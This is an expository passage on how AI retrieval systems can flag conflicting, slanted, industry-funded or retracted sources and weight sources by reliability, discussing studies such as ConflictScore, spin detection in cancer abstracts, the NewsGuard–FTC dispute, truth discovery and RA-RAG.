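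To test the check, Liu and colleagues assembled 2,293 claims with documents from existing datasets. Some documents contained planted falsehoods, some used ambiguous names, and others took sides on contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the check found 90% of the conflicts and reported a conflict in 2% of the cases that had none. On the contentious questions this false alarm rate was 16%, but it was measured on only 79 cases. The team examined 50 errors, and in 28 of them the dataset's label was wrong. Another 11 involved documents that contradicted themselves, such as an article that described evidence that cats can read human emotions but ended by denying that they can.

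The team then had three models write short reports on 100 contentious topics, using passages that disagreed. One prompt didn't mention disagreement, a second asked the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and a third gave detailed rules for attributing information and noting conflicts. The table shows the average share of conflicted claims (CS-C):

| Model | Plain prompt | Asked to hedge | Detailed rules |
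|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

Asking for balance barely changed the scores, perhaps partly because of how they were measured. If a report says that one study found a benefit and another found none, the software may split the sentence into two claims, each with one document that supports it and another that contradicts it. A fair account of both sides can then score badly. Liu and colleagues suspect that this affected the detailed prompt's scores, and they call these results suggestive rather than conclusive.

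The check was more useful when the model received the warning and answered again. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, this raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 84.9% to 89.0%. Three other models gained between 1.0 and 2.4 points. General instructions to attend to the evidence, without the check, helped less. Some second answers were worse than the first. Asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore, one model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents said chewing was illegal too.

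ConflictScore gives every document equal weight, so it can report that the documents on Relomine disagree but not that the newspaper misread a chart. It is also slow, because checking an answer's 20 claims against 10 documents takes 200 comparisons.

### When the wording is slanted

Most automatic slant detectors learn from news articles labelled as left, centre or right. The usual datasets give every article the label that AllSides assigns to its outlet. In *Empirical Evaluation of Three Common Assumptions in Building Political Media Bias Datasets*, Ganguly, Kulshrestha and colleagues identify three assumptions: that an article shares its outlet's slant, that the labellers' own politics don't affect the labels, and that an outlet leans the same way on every topic.

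Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, investigated what detectors learn from such labels. They trained six detectors, all much smaller than current chatbots, which predicted the political label correctly for 78% to 87% of articles. They then retrained only each detector's final layer to predict the outlet. The predictions were correct for 54% to 78% of articles, so the detectors had retained a great deal of information about who published each article. Some of this is unavoidable, since an article's politics narrows down the possible outlets.

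Their next test gives stronger evidence that the detectors relied on this information. The researchers added sentences typical of one outlet, one at a time, to the start of articles from other outlets. Some had no political content, such as "You can unsubscribe at any time", which was common in articles from *Politico*. For the detector built on BERT, an early language model, the most effective sentences each changed the predicted politics of 62% of articles on average. Because this figure leaves out less effective sentences, it indicates how badly a detector can fail but doesn't estimate how often one will.

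A detector that recognises the outlet rather than the slant is least useful where a warning matters most, on a slanted article from a trusted outlet. Suppose a centrist newspaper publishes 90 balanced articles and ten slanted ones, and the dataset labels all 100 as centre. The detector will match every label but miss all ten slanted articles. The standard accuracy test won't reveal the problem, because it uses the same labels. The detector will also raise a false alarm on a balanced article in a partisan newspaper.

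Chun and colleagues also built a detector designed to ignore sentences typical of an outlet. Inserted sentences changed its predictions for only 2% to 18% of articles, depending on the outlet and the type of sentence, but its accuracy was 67.6%, compared with about 80% for the ordinary detectors. The real loss of accuracy may be smaller, because the test still labelled each article by its outlet's leaning. A detector that correctly recognised a left-leaning article in a right-leaning newspaper would be marked wrong.

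Other detectors look for biased language instead of political sides. Wessel and Horych (2024), in *Beyond the Surface*, found that these detectors focus too heavily on rare, strongly loaded words. The journal article on Relomine contains no such words, so they would probably miss its slant.

Large language models can judge slant without training on outlet labels, but an outlet's name still affects their judgement. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, whether news articles leaned left, right or neither. They then repeated the question with the names of nine outlets, such as *The Guardian* and Fox News, attached to the same articles. The names tended to shift the models' judgements towards the outlets' reputations, most often when the article itself had little slant. Invented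 names had similar effects, so the models were responding partly to how a name sounds.

Park and Kim tried to remove the effect by having GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrite the instructions. They measured the size of the shifts and how well their direction matched each outlet's politics, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen2.5 72B, agreement fell from 0.605 to 0.088, but the size of the shifts fell only from 0.439 to 0.385. Park and Kim concluded that the model had become insensitive to the names. However, a model that ignored the names would score 0 for size and about 0.33 for agreement, because a small shift counts as correct for centrist outlets. Qwen was therefore still responding to the names, though no longer in the expected direction. The same instructions worked better for Gemma 2 27B, reducing the size of its shifts from 0.479 to 0.178.

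Hiding the outlet's name is a simpler precaution when the task is to judge the wording, although the results with inserted sentences show that the text still contains other clues to the outlet. When asked for a summary, one of Park and Kim's models, Llama 3.3 70B, occasionally added a useful and unexpected warning that the article's stance didn't match the outlet named in the prompt.

### A firmer standard in medicine

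Slant is easier to identify when a text contains the facts needed to check its wording. For example, researchers running a clinical trial normally choose a primary outcome, the main result they will use to judge the treatment. An abstract contains *spin* if it stresses the treatment's benefits even though the treatment didn't improve that outcome.

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on 30 cancer trial abstracts that contained spin and 30 versions rewritten to remove it. The models classified 67% correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%, while the weakest models gave every abstract the same label.

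Models that could detect spin were still influenced by it. Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate the treatment's likely benefit from 0 to 10. All of them, including those that were good at detecting spin, gave higher ratings when the abstract contained spin, and the difference was larger than the 0.71 points found in an earlier study of clinicians and cancer researchers. The models also carried the spin into summaries for the general public. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the treatments from these summaries, its ratings averaged 2.47 points higher for treatments whose original abstracts contained spin.

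A developer therefore has to request the warning as a separate step and make sure the model uses it. Yun and colleagues found that suitable prompts can reduce the influence of spin; one approach they tried was telling the models which abstracts contained it. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on 250 cancer trials with three GPT models, using the primary outcome as the standard.

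### Who paid for the study

An article's wording may not reveal that its funder has an interest in the result. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a review of nutrition research in which studies fully funded by industry were seven times as likely as those without industry funding to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

Software can often identify who funded a study if the authors disclosed it. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research* (DeBono, Amar and colleagues, 2025) applies InfluenceMapper to 2,046 studies of whether benzene, cobalt and aspartame cause cancer. The tool extracts the funding statement, acknowledgements and declarations of interest from each paper. A version of GPT-4o mini, trained further on 7,861 annotated papers, then lists the organisations and their relationships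 to the study and its authors.

When the tool reported that an industry body had funded a study, it was almost always right. It made more mistakes about individual authors, particularly about who had received research money. DeBono and colleagues checked only the relationships that the tool reported, so they don't know how many it missed.

People still had to decide which organisations belonged to industry. The model had difficulty with vague names such as the Benzene Health Research Consortium, so the researchers looked up unfamiliar organisations online. The tool also can't find a payment that nobody disclosed. In 52 studies, at least one author worked for an industry body but declared no relationship with one.

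A RAG developer could run such a tool on an article before splitting it into passages, then attach the tool's output to each passage. The model would then receive the twelve-week result on Relomine together with the fact that the drug's maker had paid the researchers.

### Retracted papers

*Retracting* a paper means formally withdrawing it, for example because its data are unreliable. In a 2025 study, researchers asked ChatGPT to evaluate the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that raised other serious concerns. They asked about each paper 30 times. None of the 6,510 responses mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, according to the University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors*.

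Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models whether papers had been retracted. The models had no web access and saw only the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted papers. All the retractions happened before October 2023, early enough to appear in the training data. GPT-OSS 120B identified 18% of the papers as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%, and the reasons they gave were often wrong.

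Web access helps, but not enough. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, they requested an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for eight papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are made specifically for researchers, did so for none. The number of retracted papers included without a warning in the overviews and article lists ranged from two for Microsoft Copilot to eight for SciSpace. The scoring was strict, and an answer that called a retracted paper "controversial" counted as wrong.

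Another test checked whether 21 chatbots could separate a paper from its author's reputation. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a list of 132 references, with 50 retracted papers by the German researcher Joachim Boldt, 50 of his papers that journals had not retracted, and 32 by other people called J. Boldt. The chatbots didn't reliably pick out the retracted papers and gave different results for the same prompt.

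Despite these failures, software could produce the warning by looking up each paper in Retraction Watch's database of retractions before the model reads it. Thelwall's results suggest that models would detect a label in the text. Three papers in his comparison set had titles that began with "RETRACTED:", and when the models received the full articles, they identified the retraction in eight of nine attempts. A lookup would still miss a newspaper story or Wikipedia page that repeats a retracted paper's findings without linking to it.

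### What all the documents leave out

A corpus might contain five articles on Relomine, all of which report the twelve-week result. A six-month trial that is missing from the corpus may have confirmed the benefit, or found that it had almost disappeared. The five articles are identical in both cases, so a program that reads only those articles, however much it is improved, must give the same warning, or no warning, in both.

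The other checks may not help either. If a system answers from these articles that Relomine reduces migraines by 1.5 days a month, ConflictScore will be 0, its best possible value, because no document contradicts the answer. A slant detector may find only measured language. A funding check would reveal whether the drug's maker had paid for all five studies, but if the documents were newspaper reports of a single study, they might not mention who funded it.

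A real abstract used by Yun and colleagues shows the same problem on a smaller scale. It describes a breast cancer treatment as "at least as effective" as its comparator and highlights how long tumours responded. The version without spin adds that the time until treatment failed didn't differ significantly between the groups, and that death rates were 35.4% with the treatment and 33.5% with the comparator. A reader could notice the original's optimistic tone but couldn't recover those figures from it.

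To detect an omission, a system needs some expectation of what the documents should contain. For a medical trial, that expectation could come from a public register where researchers list the outcomes they plan to measure. If the register lists a six-month outcome for Relomine and no document reports it, the system can warn the reader without knowing the result. A standard list of questions about a drug, such as how long the trial lasted and how many patients dropped out, would serve a similar purpose.

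A sceptical reader might notice, without checking a trial register, that a twelve-week trial can't show whether a drug works for a year, but models may miss this. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) tested 24 models against reviews in which experts had assessed the available studies, and found that the models did not treat studies with design flaws sceptically. The problem is harder in many other fields because they have no equivalent of a trial register. For example, no public list sets out which facts a news story about a strike should include.

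### Does every warning need a neutral standard?

A system needs some idea of an unslanted text before it can call another text slanted, and people disagree about what an unslanted text would be. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, had three detectors label about 22,000 articles by the BBC and *The Guardian* on the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. They gave the two chatbots, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, no definition of left, right or centre. DeepSeek-V3 consistently leaned towards the label "left", while Gemini and the third detector, which was built on BERT, stayed closer to the centre. All three labelled the same articles, so the differences came from the detectors.

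Human standards change too. Park and Kim note that AllSides moved the Associated Press out of its neutral category in 2022. A system that relied on those ratings could have started flagging AP articles as left-leaning even if the agency's reporting had stayed the same.

This objection is strong against political labels but much weaker against other warnings. A system can report that two documents give different figures, that a company paid for a study or that a journal retracted a paper, without deciding what a neutral account would say. Spin in a medical abstract can also be judged against a nonpolitical standard, the primary outcome that the researchers themselves chose.

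These warnings still involve choices. DeBono and colleagues classified a partnership between Shell and the University of Texas as an industry body, and someone else might not. A system that disclosed funding from companies but not from governments or campaign groups would favour one side even if every disclosure were true. A single poor document can also make a settled question look disputed. But developers can publish their rules for such cases, and readers can then check whether the system followed them. Readers can't check the label "left" in this way if the system has no definition of it.

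### False alarms and the reader

When a problem is rare, most warnings can be wrong even if the false alarm rate is low. Thelwall's offline models, taken together, recognised 15% of the retracted papers from their titles and abstracts. They also made 28 false claims of retraction in about 48,800 usable answers on other papers, or 0.057%. If 100 papers in a collection of 100,000 had been retracted, a model with these rates would correctly flag 15 of them and wrongly flag 57 others, so about one warning in five would be right.

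Broader questions produce many more warnings. When Thelwall asked the same models whether published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, Gemma 3 27B answered yes for at least 97% of the articles in every journal he tested, which is too many to help a reader choose between them. Some of the reported errors were real but minor, and others didn't exist.

Accurate warnings can also mislead readers who misunderstand them. In the TruthfulQA test by Liu and colleagues, the models' first answers were correct for 77% to 83% of the questions where the check found a conflict. A reader who took "the documents disagree" to mean "this answer is probably wrong" would usually have been mistaken.

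Readers may also notice a problem and still be persuaded. In the earlier study, clinicians and cancer researchers rated abstracts with spin as less rigorous than the rewritten versions but rated the treatment as more beneficial. The effect of distrusting a source can also fade, as it did within four weeks in Hovland and Weiss's experiment. A reader could likewise remember that Relomine reduces migraines by 1.5 days a month and forget a separate note about who paid for the study. Putting the limits in the claim itself may be safer: "In a twelve-week trial funded by its maker, Relomine reduced migraines by 1.5 days a month."

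## How can the reliability of a source be measured?

A warning leaves the reader to decide how much a source should count. Software that makes this decision itself needs a *reliability weight* for each source, a number that sets how much the source counts when the system ranks documents or combines their claims. Developers can get these weights from human raters or a language model, or calculate them by comparing each source's claims with those of other sources or by tracking how answers based on it turned out.

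These methods measure different things, though their results may look alike. Human raters mostly grade an outlet's working practices, while a model's rating largely reflects the outlet's reputation in the model's training text. Comparing a source with others measures how much they agree, and feedback measures whether someone judged the answers correct. Each of these can differ from how often the source is right.

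### Ratings by people

NewsGuard's analysts judge a news site by nine pass-or-fail criteria, worth 100 points in total:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not repeatedly publish false or seriously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects its errors | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses its ownership and financing | 7.5 |
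| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers | 5 |

The total doesn't show which criteria a site failed. A site that repeatedly published falsehoods but met every other standard would score 78, while a site with faultless reporting that failed all four disclosure criteria at the bottom of the table would score 75. A developer who wants to filter for accuracy therefore needs the separate results for all nine criteria.

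The factual grade from Media Bias/Fact Check depends mainly on failed fact checks and on how well the outlet sources its stories. Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of sources whose reliability they have debated repeatedly. Its labels range from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", which means that editors should normally avoid the source. The list sometimes rates an outlet's coverage separately by subject and date. *Rolling Stone*, for example, is rated generally reliable on culture but generally unreliable for politics and society coverage published since 2011.

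*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of news site ratings and found that they ranked sites in much the same order. This makes it unlikely that the ratings reflect only one company's arbitrary judgment. But the raters apply similar criteria, so they could share mistakes. A high overall correlation is also weak evidence that raters agree on how to rank two ordinary newspapers, which is harder than ranking a national news agency above a site that invents stories.

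A more practical problem is that ratings cover only some kinds of source. NewsGuard rates over 35,000 publishers, according to the American regulator Andrew Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (March 2026). That covers much of the news people read, but a RAG corpus may consist of journal articles, regulators' files and company reports. Of the three documents on Relomine, only the newspaper story comes from the kind of publisher these raters assess. The developer has to choose a default rating for everything else. A low default penalises small and new sources that nobody has examined, but a high one lets in websites too new to have a track record.

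### The dispute over NewsGuard

Advertisers use reliability ratings to keep their ads off certain sites, so a low rating can cost a publisher money. On May 20, 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, ordered NewsGuard to hand over records of its ratings, methods, communications and customers going back to 2018.

The FTC presents its investigation as a case about collusion. Competing advertisers may each decide where to advertise, but an agreement among them to withhold advertising from certain publishers could be an illegal boycott. Ferguson, the agency's chairman, said in the March order that the FTC was investigating whether companies had used shared lists of unsuitable publishers to coordinate such a boycott. NewsGuard was one of 17 organisations with such demands outstanding, which he took as proof that the agency had not singled it out.

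NewsGuard regards the investigation as punishment for its journalism and a violation of its First Amendment right to free speech. Its evidence includes Ferguson's statements, collected in the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. In November 2024, before he became chairman, Ferguson wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. A month later he said it "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have attacked it over low ratings. The company gave the FTC more than 41,000 pages of documents before suing in February 2026. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *NewsGuard Sues FTC Over Probe Into Alleged Advertising Boycotts* (2026), NewsGuard accused the agency of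 trying to "impose their view of speech nirvana".

The FTC dropped its demand for records in April 2026, after a settlement with the advertising groups Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement bars these companies from directing a client's spending according to "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the client explicitly asks. An earlier order, which allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy a competitor, has a similar condition. NewsGuard argues that these terms shut it out of the market. A federal judge refused to suspend the Omnicom condition because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. An appeals court heard arguments on October 6, 2026 (MediaPost, *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition*, 2026). The judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the FTC had caused (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over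 Harm From FTC Orders*).

The courts may rule without deciding whether the ratings are fair, because advertisers could collude using accurate ratings and the government could retaliate against a company whose ratings were biased. A lower average score for right-leaning sites wouldn't show whether the ratings are fair either, since the gap could come from the raters' politics or from the sites' practices. A better test would give raters of different politics the same articles and correction records, with the outlets' names removed, and compare their decisions on each criterion.

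The FTC's orders apply to advertising companies, not AI developers. But a developer who licenses ratings depends on a supplier whose income and legal position can change when the government does, and is exposed to the accusation that the ratings are partisan.

### Asking a language model

A language model can rate almost any outlet in seconds. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, Yang and Menczer (2025) compared expert ratings of news sites with ratings by nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The models agreed closely with one another, at 0.79 on average, but only moderately with the experts, at 0.50.

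Agreement among models is weak evidence that a rating is right, because models learn from much the same text and nine of them can all repeat the same reputation. Yang and Menczer found that all the models they tested favoured liberal outlets by default, and that telling a model to take a partisan role shifted its ratings strongly towards that side. Larger models more often declined to rate a site for lack of information, while smaller ones made more errors. A refusal is better than an error, but it leaves obscure sites without a score, as human raters also do.

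How well a model rates sources also depends on the standard used to judge it. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) had five open models (three sizes of Qwen3 and two Llama models with 8 billion parameters) rate 10,000 web domains. They compared the ratings with PageRank, the formula behind Google's original search engine, which ranks a page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. Qwen3 32B matched PageRank best, with a rank correlation of 0.75 when it saw only the domain names and scored them in pairs.

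Giving the models text from the websites usually made their ratings worse. When Qwen3 32B scored whole lists of domains, adding the text lowered its correlation from 0.74 to 0.63. But for pairs of sites with nearly equal PageRank, the text raised the accuracy of Qwen3 14B from 52% to 84%. The models seem to have relied mainly on what they had learned about a site's name in training, and the text helped when that was not enough.

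However, PageRank measures prominence, not reliability. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a respected academic blog can have more expertise in its subject than a mainstream news aggregator with a higher PageRank. In another part of their test, they measured the "authority" of basketball players, films and songs by the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article about them, which is even further from a measure of reliability.

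They tested whether the ratings improve accuracy, using 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs. Each question came with ten web pages, deliberately drawn from both prominent and obscure sites. Qwen3 14B was right 58% of the time when it answered from all ten pages, and 77% when it used only the page from the site it had rated highest. The other four models also improved. Prominence is a useful guide on questions like these, where lifestyle blogs contradict medical institutions. The test has too few questions to show when prominence stops being useful, but a rating based on reputation would fail if a prominent outlet had a bad record on the subject.

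### Truth discovery

If nobody has rated the sources, software can estimate their reliability from how much their claims agree, a method called *truth discovery*. The method assumes that a claim is probably true if reliable sources make it, and that a source is reliable if its claims are probably true. Because each judgment depends on the other, the software initially assigns every source the same score. It then uses those scores to rate the claims and the claim ratings to rescore the sources, repeating both steps until the numbers stop changing.

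*Truth Discovery with Multiple Conflicting Information Providers on the Web* (Yin, Han and Yu, 2007) describes TruthFinder, an early method for scoring sources, and applies it to online bookshops that listed different authors for the same book. In its basic form, TruthFinder treats a claim as false only if every site that makes it is wrong, so two sites with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give a shared claim a confidence of 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96. A site's new score is the average confidence of its claims.

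Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied the idea to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They estimated the reliability of 119 million web pages using 2.8 billion facts that programs had extracted from the web. The programs often misread pages, so the method had to estimate their errors separately from errors in the pages themselves. The scores had little correlation with PageRank. Popular gossip sites, for instance, tended to have a high PageRank but a low accuracy score, which is a good reason not to treat prominence as a measure of reliability.

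### How many weak sources outweigh a strong one?

Once the software has an estimate of how often each source is right, it can combine their answers by a weighted vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and a source is right with probability p. The best weight for its vote is then:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A source that is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to give the true answer as the false one, so its weight is ln 9 (the natural logarithm of 9), or 2.20. A source that is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41, and one that is right half the time has a weight of 0, because its answer carries no information.

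Suppose the strong source answers yes and several weaker ones answer no. Five weak sources have a combined weight of 2.03, which is less than the strong source's weight, so "yes" is more likely. Six have a combined weight of 2.43, which makes "no" slightly more likely, at 56%. But if all six copied one text, they count as a single source with a weight of 0.41, and the probability of "yes" is 86%. The votes look the same in both cases, so we need to know where the sources got their answers to tell which answer is more likely.

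The formula is correct only if the sources err independently, so that one source's mistake does not make another's more likely. Copying breaks this condition, and so does a shared bias, even when every author writes a separate text. In the loop of truth discovery, the damage goes further than one wrong answer. Imagine ten yes-or-no questions about drugs and five sources. Three sources depend on the manufacturers and give the same wrong answer to four of the questions. The other two are independent and always right. In the first round every source has one vote, so the three win all four disputed questions by three votes to two. The software then scores each source by how often it agreed with the winners:

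| Sources | Answers that are really right | Score after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Three that share a bias | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Two independent ones | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The scores rank the sources in the reverse order of their actual reliability. The three biased sources have more weight in the next round, so further rounds confirm the result. Adding more sources with the same bias would increase the software's confidence in it.

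Software can use shared mistakes to detect some copying between sources, an idea that Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava (2009) developed in *Integrating Conflicting Data*. Two accurate sources will agree on many true claims even if neither copied the other. But if a question has nine equally likely wrong answers, two independent sources that are both wrong will choose the same one only one time in nine. If both are wrong on five such questions, the chance that they match on all five is about one in 59,000. This method works for misspelt author names in a bookshop's listings, but less well for yes-or-no questions, where everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. It also requires the software to identify which claims are errors, and in the drug example the software classifies the shared errors as true.

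### RA-RAG: truth discovery with a language model

Older methods needed claims in neat tables. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, used a language model to get comparable answers from ordinary text. Their system, RA-RAG, keeps each source's documents separate and scores the sources before any user asks a question:

1. Software turns claims in the documents into test questions. A page that blames COVID-19 on 5G networks, for example, leads to the question of what causes COVID-19.
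2. The language model answers each question once per source, using only that source's documents, or replies "I don't know" if they contain nothing relevant. A second model groups answers with the same meaning.
3. Every source starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the answer with the highest total weight wins.
4. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out every "I don't know".
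5. The source's new weight is N × reliability − 1, where N is the number of sources. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat until the weights settle.

In one RA-RAG example, six simulated sources were asked when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would begin. Two answered November 2018, one November 2017, and three didn't know. A simple majority vote chooses 2018, which is wrong. RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the two sources that answered 2018 at 0.26 and 0.32, which gave them weights of 0.56 and 0.92, or 1.48 together. The source that answered 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so RA-RAG chose 2017.

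These weights give more influence to the number of agreeing sources than the logarithmic ones do. With six sources, a source that is 90% accurate has a weight of 4.4 and one that is 60% accurate has 2.6, so two weak sources outvote the strong one. That makes sense if a question has many possible answers, because two independent sources are then unlikely to make the same mistake. (With six possible answers and evenly spread errors, the exact weight is ln(5p / (1 − p)), and two weak sources again win, by 4.03 to 3.81.) But if the sources have copied one another, these weights give even more influence to the copies.

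A less obvious problem with step 2 is that the model may answer from its parametric knowledge, and the source then gets credit for the answer. When Llama 3 8B received only irrelevant documents, it still answered 26% of one set of questions correctly. Hwang and colleagues lowered this figure to 4% by adding a filter that replaces an answer with "I don't know" if the documents don't support it. In a test with one reliable source and four bad ones that rarely had anything relevant, the filter raised the accuracy of the final answers from 49.0% to 53.7%.

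For the main test, the team built sources from three standard sets of questions. Each source had documents on about 60% of the questions. One version had nine sources, some of which gave true information 90% of the time and others only 10%. RA-RAG estimated their reliability from 200 questions and then answered 1,400 others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3 8B on one of the three sets:

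| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary RAG | Equal votes | RA-RAG | Votes weighted by true reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 5 | 40.9 | 55.7 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
| 7 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

RA-RAG did almost as well as a system that was given the true reliabilities, even when seven of the nine sources were mostly false. This result depends on how the team built the sources. Whenever a source was meant to be wrong, the team gave it one of nine false answers at random, so the bad sources contradicted one another and two good sources were often enough to form the largest group. False claims in real documents tend to be less varied. The websites of the Pravda network, for example, repeat the same stories. If the seven bad sources had all given the same false answer, they would have won the first vote and received high scores, as in the example with the drugs.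 The test therefore shows only that RA-RAG can cope with many unreliable sources when they disagree with one another.

Asking every source separately would be slow in a large system, so RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source, works down the list, and stops once four have given a relevant answer. With 1,000 simulated sources, this took GPT-4o mini an average of 8.7 requests per question instead of 1,000, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Using the four most reliable sources without checking for relevance lowered accuracy to 68.9%, because some of them had nothing on the subject.

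Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on two politicians and an account on X that shares breaking news. GPT-4o mini checked their statements against the top 20 results from Google News:

| Source | Statements | Estimated share true | Share true according to fact checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 104 | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| Account on X | 244 | 66.0% | 73.8% |

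The estimates are close and put the three in the right order. But the politicians' statements came from PolitiFact, a website that picks statements in need of checking, so the figures don't show what share of all a politician's statements are true. Such statements also get a lot of coverage, which gives the software plenty to compare. The individual verdicts were right for about 94% of the politicians' statements but only 80% of the more recent posts on X. Hwang and colleagues expect specialised subjects to be harder still, because few other sources discuss them.

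### Learning from feedback

Agreement can show which documents support the same claim, but not whether the claim is true. An outside signal, such as a user's report that an answer was wrong, can settle this. Software then has to work out which documents led to the answer and adjust its estimate of their reliability. Most documents will never receive a report, so *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li and Chen, 2026) presents a way to use a few reports to estimate reliability across a corpus.

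Their system, TrustPropRAG, links pairs of documents that support each other, contradict each other or come from the same source. It then gives every document a trust score t between 0 and 1, choosing the scores that make this total as small as possible:

Σ w(tᵢ − tⱼ)² + Σ w(tᵢ + tⱼ − 1)² + Σ (tᵢ − yᵢ)²

The first sum covers pairs of documents that support each other or share a source, and it is smallest when both have the same score. The second covers contradicting pairs, where the two scores should add up to 1. In both sums, w is the software's confidence in the link. The third sum covers documents with feedback, where y is close to 1 after a good report and close to 0 after a bad one.

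Suppose the regulator's assessment of Relomine contradicts the newspaper story, and a blog repeats the newspaper. If a user confirms the assessment and y is exactly 1, scores of 1 for the assessment and 0 for the newspaper and the blog bring the total to zero. The blog gets a low score although nobody reported it and the software never compared it with the assessment. Without the user's confirmation, scores of 0 for the assessment and 1 for the newspaper and the blog would fit just as well, so the scores depend on the user being right.

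Li and Chen tested the system on three sets of 300 questions, half of them with planted documents that supported a wrong answer, and provided feedback on 30% of the documents. When the system considered trust scores in choosing five documents per question, 77% to 96% of its choices were factual, compared with 38% to 57% for ordinary retrieval. In a further comparison on two of the sets, 51% of ordinary retrieval's choices were factual. This rose to 62% when the system used the feedback without spreading it to other documents, to 79% when it spread the feedback through support and contradiction between documents, and to 92% when it also used links between documents from the same source.

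The last step is the least convincing. These two sets had no information about sources, so Li and Chen invented sources by grouping the documents, and they put the factual and planted ones in separate groups. This made every link between documents from the same source a reliable clue. Real outlets mix good and bad work, so the 79% is a safer guide to what the method can do.

The feedback was also simulated from existing labels. The answers still improved when 40% of the labels were wrong, but those errors were random, so correct labels nearby could offset them. Users who share a misconception make the same error repeatedly. Users may also approve of an answer because it is pleasant to read, even if its sources are poor.

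In *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025) scored whole sources instead. Each source starts with 10 points. After each answer, the software estimates how much each document contributed, then adds that amount to its source's score if the answer was correct and subtracts it if not. In a November 2025 simulation, six sources held the same documents with between 0% and 100% of the key words corrupted. The clean source supplied about 40% of the documents used for the first 100 questions and over 80% later. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy was 42.7% with the scores, 30.6% without them, and 44.2% with only clean documents.

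When each source held only some of the documents, the scores raised accuracy from 28.7% to just 30.6%. The most reliable source often had nothing on the question, and its high score brought irrelevant documents to the top. Real sources are nearly always incomplete, so the smaller gain is probably closer to what a developer should expect.

A running total also favors sources that are used often. Suppose each source starts with 10 points, gains 0.1 for every correct answer it contributes to and loses 0.1 for every wrong one. A source with 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones would have 12 points, while a source with nine correct answers and one wrong one would have 10.8. The system will therefore use the first source more, even though it is right 60% of the time and the second is right 90% of the time. Dividing by the number of answers would remove this advantage, but new sources would then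 have scores based on very little evidence.

Lu and colleagues' system records its scores on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single participant can alter, to prevent an administrator from secretly favouring some sources. Each update costs between one and three US cents. Anyone can use the ledger to trace a change in a score to a particular question, but not to check whether the user who judged the answer was honest or well informed.

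### What one number per source leaves out

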